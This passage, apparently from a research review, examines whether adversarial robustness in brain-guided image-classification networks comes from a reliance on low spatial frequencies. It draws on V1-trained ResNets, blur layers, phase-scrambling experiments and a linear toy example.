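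Robustness was measured as the average size of the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that changes the network's answer to a chosen wrong class. The perturbation spectrum was summarised by its half-power frequency, the frequency below which half of a perturbation's energy lies. This is expressed as a fraction of the sampling frequency, and a flat spectrum would score about 0.40.

| Network and data (greyscale) | Smallest perturbation, ordinary training | Smallest perturbation, brain-trained | Half-power frequency, ordinary training | Half-power frequency, brain-trained |
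|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, mouse | 1.34/255 | 3.09/255 | 0.442 | 0.316 |
| VGG-19, TinyImageNet, monkey | 1.93/255 | 2.64/255 | 0.316 | 0.306 |

The mouse network became more than twice as hard to fool, and its perturbations moved clearly towards low frequencies. It also followed the low-frequency image in hybrids at a lower cutoff than before. Li and colleagues trace this to the mouse's blurry vision. At the image size used in the experiments, a typical mouse V1 neuron responds most strongly to about 2.7 cycles per image, and a monkey neuron to about 16.3.

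The monkey network's robustness is harder to explain by frequency. Its half-power frequency shifted by only 8% as much as the mouse network's. If robustness rose in proportion to the shift, the smallest perturbation would have grown by about 10%, but it grew by 37%. The comparison is rough because the two networks differ in architecture and data, but Li and colleagues also suggest that monkey V1 encodes robust features that aren't low-frequency.

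Other work links robustness to more than the lowest frequencies. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* found that units in robust networks have frequency preferences closer to those of macaque V1 neurons. In *Empirical Advocacy of Bio-inspired Models for Robust Image Recognition* (2022), networks with brain-like designs relied on a mix of low and middle frequencies and resisted small attacks.

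### A blur built into the network

To test the role of frequency, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 behind a fixed Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels. They report that the blur made CIFAR-10 networks about as robust as several published methods designed for robustness. At first sight, this contradicts the result of Huang and colleagues, whose low-pass network had no resistance.

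But the blur differs from the filter in the low-pass experiment, which left the low frequencies at full strength and was absent during the attack. By our arithmetic, the blur passes 96% of a wave with 1 cycle across a CIFAR-10 image, half of one with 4 cycles and 6% of one with 8. An attacker using the 8-cycle wave must therefore make it about 16 times as strong to have the same effect as without the blur. The blur weakens the network's evidence at that frequency by the same factor, so the network could cancel the protection by increasing its weights, but it may not learn to do so fully.

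Measuring accuracy at a large fixed budget can hide a moderate gain in robustness. The mouse network's average smallest perturbation is 3.09/255, more than double the other network's 1.34/255, but both networks would get almost every image wrong at a budget of 8/255.

Both too much and too little blur reduced accuracy on images with common corruptions. Frequency preference predicted the robustness of other networks less well on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues suggest that some robust features in larger photographs may not be low-frequency.

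### The width of the band

A network might also become robust by concentrating on the right frequency band, which need not be the lowest. In the noise experiment of Subramanian and colleagues, people used a one-octave band from about 28 to 56 cycles across an ImageNet photograph, or stripes between two and four pixels wide. The networks used much wider bands, and Subramanian and colleagues suggest that narrowing these to match the human band might make networks more robust.

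In their own results for adversarially trained networks, by contrast, the more robust networks generally had wider bands. The band's width, its centre and the network's peak sensitivity to noise together accounted for 66% of the variation in accuracy under attack. With three measurements and about ten networks, though, even unrelated numbers would account for about a third of the variation on average.

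The band also can't widen steadily with robustness across the whole range, because the network with the widest band was trained at an ℓ2 budget of 1, while others were trained at budgets of 3 and 5. Some of the widening may also come from the networks' trouble with the low-contrast photographs in the test.

### Steering a network towards chosen frequencies

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested both the low-frequency and human-band ideas experimentally. They started from ResNet-18 networks trained to classify 50 ImageNet categories while matching their last internal layer to human brain scans. Each network was matched to activity in one of seven regions, from V1 up to the temporal-occipital area (TO), which helps recognise objects. Guidance from higher regions produced more robust networks. Guidance from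 random signals, or from scans paired with the wrong images, did not produce these gains.

They attacked each network with a perturbation budget of 4/255 and measured the share of the successful perturbations' energy in each frequency band. They then compared the change in each band's share with the gain in robustness, both relative to an unguided network.

| Band, cycles per image | Rank correlation with robustness |
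|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 (the human band) | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

A rank correlation compares the order of the networks and ignores the size of the differences between them. With ten networks, 0.98 means that the order by robustness and the order by the human band's share differ by two swaps of neighbours. The correlation is therefore compatible with very small shifts in the shares, and the shifts here were small. The bands also aren't independent tests, since a larger share in one band means a smaller combined share in the others.

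The pattern does not fit well with a simple division into robust low frequencies and non-robust high ones. Perturbations for the most robust networks had less energy at the highest frequencies, as expected, but they also had less at 7 to 14 cycles and more at 28 to 56, which is fairly fine detail.

To find out whether these shifts cause robustness, Shao and colleagues trained new networks to prefer particular bands, using a method called phase scrambling. A grating's phase determines where its light and dark stripes fall. Edges and shapes appear where many gratings line up. Phase scrambling keeps every grating's strength but moves its stripes to random positions outside the chosen band. The new phase is the angle of

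M · e^(iφ) + (1 − M) · e^(iφ′),

where φ is the original phase, φ′ is a random one and M is a number between 0 and 1 for each frequency. With M = 1 the grating stays where it was, and with M = 0 its position is completely random.

The altered image has nearly the same power spectrum as the original, but only the chosen band still shows the object. Scrambling the other bands discourages a network from using them, and does so more strongly than filtering. A filter only removes the evidence from some training images, so the network can still use it in the rest, whereas scrambling replaces the evidence with misleading content.

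They altered either 30% or 50% of the training images, trained five networks for each condition, and tested them on ordinary photographs. They measured robustness as the area under the curve of accuracy against perturbation budget, from 1/255 to 7/255.

| Content left intact in the altered images | Robustness compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 28 to 56 cycles | Markedly lower, and worse when more images were altered |
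| Below 3.5 cycles | About the same or slightly higher |
| Low frequencies, with a gradual cutoff | About the same or slightly higher |
| 28 to 56 cycles in some images, below 3.5 in others | Lower |
| Everything except 28 to 56 cycles | Lower |
| Everything except frequencies below 3.5 cycles | Lower still |

The perturbation spectra confirmed that the networks had shifted towards the chosen bands, so emphasising the band with the nearly perfect correlation during training made networks less robust. Emphasising it together with the lowest frequencies, which gave a profile closer to that of the brain-guided networks, didn't improve robustness either. Nor did training on filtered images instead of scrambled ones, in any condition.

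The answer is less clear for low frequencies. In its results, the paper describes the low-frequency networks as "comparable or slightly improved", but its methods state that no frequency-trained network did better than ordinary training, so any gain must have been small. The low-frequency networks did better in a separate comparison, where their training matched that of the brain-guided networks. One shifted about twice as far towards low frequencies as the guided networks but was no more robust than any of them. Another, trained with a mixture of gradual cutoffs, shifted up to four times as far and matched the network guided by the lateral occipital area (LO).

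Shao and colleagues call these gains modest for such large shifts. But LO is the second-highest of the seven regions they list, and they report that guidance from higher regions makes networks more robust. If robustness rises with each step up the list, the second network was at least as robust as all but one of the guided networks. Low-frequency training may therefore be able to produce much of the benefit of brain guidance, though guidance may produce it in another way, since the LO-guided network barely shifted towards low frequencies.

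### How a shift can accompany robustness without causing it

A small linear example shows that a network's reliance on low frequencies and its robustness need not change together. Suppose the network's score is a weighted sum of the strengths of three patterns: a bold coarse one of strength 1, a faint coarse one of strength 0.1 and a faint fine one of strength 0.1. The network's answer changes when the score reaches zero. If the patterns are independent, the length of the shortest successful perturbation is the score divided by the length of the weight vector, and the perturbation's energy is divided among the patterns in proportion to their squared weights.

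| Network | Weights (bold coarse, faint coarse, faint fine) | Share of perturbation energy at low frequencies | Shortest successful perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1, 4, 8 | 21% | 0.24 |
| Ignores fine detail | 1, 4, 0 | 100% | 0.34 |
| Mostly ignores faint patterns | 1, 0.5, 1 | 56% | 0.77 |

The second network has the larger frequency shift, but the third is more than twice as robust. The third network relies less on all faint evidence, and its perturbations move towards low frequencies only because more of that evidence was fine than coarse. In a group of networks that had reduced their faint weights by different amounts, the frequency shift would correlate perfectly with robustness. But forcing a network to ignore fine detail would improve robustness less than this correlation suggests, because the faint coarse pattern would remain.

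Shao and colleagues express the same idea, that training on scrambled images teaches a network which frequencies to use but not which patterns to use within them. Their frequency-trained networks also grouped images about as differently from the human brain as ordinary networks did, apart from slight gains in one condition. However, they changed only the training images. Building a frequency preference into the architecture, as the blur layer does, might work better, but such a layer also changes the gradients that an attacker uses, which makes its benefit harder to measure.

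If low-frequency reliance were the main cause of the guided networks' robustness, a shift two to four times as large should have produced a gain at least as large as the best guided network's. Explaining the robustness from adversarial training this way would require a larger gain. Crawford and colleagues found that changing the features their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network shared with others took an average perturbation of about 13/255. We could conclude that high frequencies account for most of the difference only if a network that ignores them came close to that figure. The mouse-trained network, which had the clearest frequency shift among the brain-trained ones, reached 3.09/255.
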